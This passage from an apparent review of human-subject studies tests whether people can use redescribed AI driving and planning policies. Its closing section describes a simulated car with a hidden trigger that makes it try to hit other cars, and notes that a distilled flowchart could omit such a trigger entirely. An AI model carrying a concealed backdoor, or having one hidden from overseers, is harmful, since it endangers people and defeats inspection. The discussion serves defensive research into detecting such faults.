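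The participants with an aid had a simpler task than planning a route. The researchers replaced every predicate with a colour and marked each stop with the colours that applied to it, so participants didn't have to work out whether a stop was "on the best route so far". In the notation used for other redescriptions, this tested whether people could apply g when a computer had already calculated φ. The participants also didn't know that the numbers were payoffs, and they never chose a route. Their scores are what they would have earned if they had taken the best route their clicks uncovered.

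Qian and colleagues ran a similar test with a tree distilled from a network that plays Ms. Pac-Man. Fifty people received the feature values for four situations and traced the tree to find its action in each. No comparison group used another format, and since the features have no stated meaning, even perfect answers would show only that people can compare numbers. The questions give values for features 2, 4 and 12, some above 20,000, but the printed tree starts with feature 13 and a threshold of 0.81, so the participants probably used a different version of the tree.

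### Advice that people could ignore

People outside a laboratory are free to disregard a decision aid, so Becker and colleagues ran a second experiment with 109 people and two more realistic tasks. This time a program generated the steps, which had previously been written by hand. The program finds the order in which the parts of the formula become true in the demonstrations and looks for conditions that mark the change from one part to the next. It then removes predicates that make the demonstrations less probable. People still wrote the dictionary, and the researchers chose the wording that pilot participants followed most often.

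In the road-trip task, participants planned a cheap route to a city with an airport and could look up hotel prices for $10 each. Hotels along the way cost between $30 and $45. A hotel cost $20 in one airport city and at least $260 in the others, so it made sense to look up the airport cities first. In the mortgage task, participants could reveal up to three interest rates before choosing one of three mortgages, and the rates for the last and longest period mattered most. The advice in both tasks was to look at the most distant items first and stop after finding the lowest possible value.

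| Measure | Without advice (54 people) | With advice (55 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Road trip: click agreement | 27.9% | 49.8% |
| Road trip: average score | 237.4 | 276.3 |
| Mortgage: click agreement | 50.4% | 82.9% |
| Mortgage: cheapest one chosen | 46.8% | 80.7% |

A randomly chosen participant who received advice had a 66% chance of doing better on the road trip task than one who did not, and a 78% chance on the mortgage task. This is good evidence that the advice improves decisions, but weaker evidence for the automatic method, because no group received a simple hint written by a person, such as "check the final destination first".

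People often did not follow the advice even when it was on the screen. In 21% of the rounds in which they did not follow it, they looked up nothing, and in another 35% they started with the nearest items.

Some departures from the advice may show understanding. Participants knew that one airport city always had a $20 hotel. If a trip has two airport cities and the first is expensive, the second must be the cheap one, and looking it up wastes $10. The advice still includes that lookup, so someone who reasons correctly and skips it scores lower on click agreement.

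Becker and colleagues say they can't tell whether people understood why the strategy works or simply obeyed it. Removing the advice and changing the task so that prices vary most at the first stop would help to separate the two. People who had understood the reason would look there first, while those who had only learned the rule would keep checking the airports.

### Predicting the next action

Someone who works alongside a controller needs to predict its actions rather than imitate them. In *Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies*, Tambwekar and Gombolay (2023) tested how well 231 people could predict the actions of a simulated self-driving car. Participants watched four short clips and predicted the car's next actions, choosing from five options each time. They then answered the same questions with a description of the car's policy, each using one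 of four formats: a decision tree, a program of if-else statements, text generated from the tree, or a simplified and indented version of that text.

People answered about 1.3 more of the four questions correctly with the tree than with the simplified text, and about 1.1 more than with the basic text. But they rated the simplified text as more useful than either the tree or the program. The format had no significant effect on their trust in the car. One participant wrote that the program made them "second guess" their first answer.

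Ratings are therefore a poor substitute for a test, so the physicians' high ratings of the recurrent trees in *POETREE* warrant caution. The best format may also depend on the reader. Only 46 of the 231 participants reported any experience of computer science, and people with little experience did relatively better with the simplified text, so the tree's advantage may be small or absent for them.

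The description in this study encoded the policy that drove the car. When a redescription only approximates the policy, its errors add to the readers' own mistakes. If people trace a tree correctly 90% of the time and the tree agrees with the network 78% of the time, as in the power-grid example, they will predict the network's action correctly in only about 70% of cases, not counting those where an error happens to lead to the right answer.

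*Interpreting Neural Policies with Disentangled Tree Representations* (2022) includes a small study, which it calls minimal, of rules extracted from a driving network. People saw the camera image and the rules, and guessed which of two steering angles the network would output. They did better than chance, but the image alone may have been enough for many of the guesses. Comparing them with a group that saw only the images would show how much the rules add.

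Studies can also ask for both opinions and predictions, which makes it possible to detect explanations that people like but can't use. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), participants read explanations that a language model wrote with the help of a distilled tree. They judged whether each explanation was reasonable and helpful, and predicted the agent's next move.

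### Noticing faults

To find a fault in a policy, a reader has to compare what it does with what it should do, including in situations nobody has pointed out. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested this with 62 people and a game of capture the flag on a grid. The rules for plans were specifications in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "never enter this area during the first 20 steps", rather than a redescription of a network. Participants had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win the game, whether some could lose, or whether no plan could obey them.

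On average, people were right 45% of the time. Half of the specifications were valid, so a person who always answered "valid" would have been right about 50% of the time. People tended to accept the rules they were shown. Most of their answers were right for valid rules and wrong for rules that allowed a loss.

Each specification appeared as a formula, indented text or a decision tree, and the format made no significant difference. Familiarity with formal methods helped somewhat, but participants were almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers that describe such specifications as interpretable, and none had tested that claim on people other than its authors.

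The task was harder than reading a policy, because a specification allows many plans and participants had to imagine the ones that could fail. Readers of distilled trees could still tend to accept what they read. Ashok and colleagues found a modelling mistake by reading a small tree for a cruise controller, but they were experts who knew how the car should behave.

A more direct test would use a policy with a known fault, as *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) does. A simulated car drives normally until a trigger, such as being in a particular lane above another car, switches it to a different policy. In one version, it then tries to hit other cars. Participants look for the trigger by asking to see certain kinds of behaviour or watching a summary of selected clips.

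The same design would work with flowcharts and trees, provided the researchers first check that the simplified policy still contains the fault. A rare trigger may affect only a few demonstrations, and AI-Interpret could set those aside because no short formula covers them. The flowchart would then describe a car that always drives normally, and no reader could detect the fault from it.
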